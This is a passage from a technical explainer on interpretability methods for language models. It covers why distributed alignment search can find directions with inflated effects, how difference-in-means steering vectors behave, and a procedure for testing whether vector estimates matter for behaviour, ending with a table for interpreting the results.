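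Training methods that reward large effects tend to find such directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this when it trains a direction to make the model give the source text's answer as confidently as possible. In a small Qwen model given a film review, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a DAS direction just before the output had three times the effect of the whole activation. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input. They repeated this result in fourteen models. They conclude that a larger effect from a learned direction is not in itself stronger evidence about the network.

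This explains why some learned directions have implausibly large effects, but it does not settle the earlier dispute. In the small network, the misleading direction changed the output by 2, exactly as much as the whole activation did. Comparing the two effects would not have revealed the problem, but removing the part of the direction that does not affect the output would have.

Difference-in-means vectors are less vulnerable to both problems because the method doesn't use the output. A unit that is zero for every input has the same mean in both poles, so it contributes nothing to the vector. If the gradient is the same for every pair of texts, then to first order, patching along the mean difference has the same average effect as patching the whole activation. Steering can still reach unusual parts of the network when the push is large enough for the first-order approximation to fail.

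### Combining re-estimation with intervention

Researchers can combine a stability test with an intervention to find out whether a vector's turn matters for behaviour.

1. Divide the examples into disjoint sets, keeping related examples together, and estimate a vector from each set.
2. Scale the vectors to the same length and steer with each on the same new prompts, at the same strengths.
3. Repeat the run with one of the vectors several times, to see how much the results vary because the model samples its words at random.
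4. Compare the remaining spread of effects with the angles between the vectors.

By the √r rule, if two independent estimates have an agreement of r, each should have, to first order, √r times the effect of the limiting vector, plus a contribution from sampling error. That contribution is usually small if the error is spread over many dimensions. Two vectors with an agreement of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, but each should have about 71 per cent of the limiting vector's effect. So similar effects from quite different vectors are expected, and don't show that the direction is irrelevant.

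Changing the number of examples is a stronger test. If the part that the estimates share causes the effect, adding examples until their agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.9 should raise the effect from 71 to 95 per cent of its limit. If the effect doesn't change as agreement rises, it probably has another cause, such as the size of the push.

The difference between the two estimates, v₁ − v₂, can also serve as a control. For difference-in-means vectors, the limiting vector cancels, so v₁ − v₂ contains only the difference between the two sampling errors. Steering with this vector, rescaled to the length of the others, tests whether the model responds to the kind of noise that the estimates contain. If the behaviour changes much, sampling noise matters for steering, and the researcher needs more data.

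Two vectors separated by a small angle can still have different effects. Unit vectors with a cosine of 0.99 differ by a vector of length 0.14. If that difference lay along the gradient g, the two vectors' effects would differ by 0.14·s|g|. A vector with a cosine of 0.1 to g has an effect of 0.1·s|g|, so the difference could be larger than the effect. Random sampling error is unlikely to line up with the gradient so closely, but a systematic difference between sources might.

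The same test therefore suits vectors from different kinds of data. In Scherbakov and colleagues' work, stories written by two different models gave vectors about 29 degrees apart. Steering with each vector, and then with the difference between them, would show whether that rotation changes the steered model's behaviour or only the style of the activations. Comparing the effects prompt by prompt matters because Braun's vectors had similar effects on average but different effects on individual questions.

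In directional ablation, the researcher projects each estimate out of the model's activations, one at a time. The effect should grow with the number of examples used to compute the estimate, since better estimates remove more of the mean difference.

| Angle between estimates | Effects on behaviour | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Similar, and larger than the controls' | The effect comes from a direction that this recipe and source reproduce |
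| Small | Different | The behaviour is sensitive to small turns, or there are too few prompts |
| Large | Similar, and larger than the controls' | The shared part probably causes the effect, which should grow with more data |
| Large | Different | Sampling noise or a systematic difference between the sets affects the behaviour |
| Any | No larger than the controls' | The test gives no evidence that the model uses the direction |
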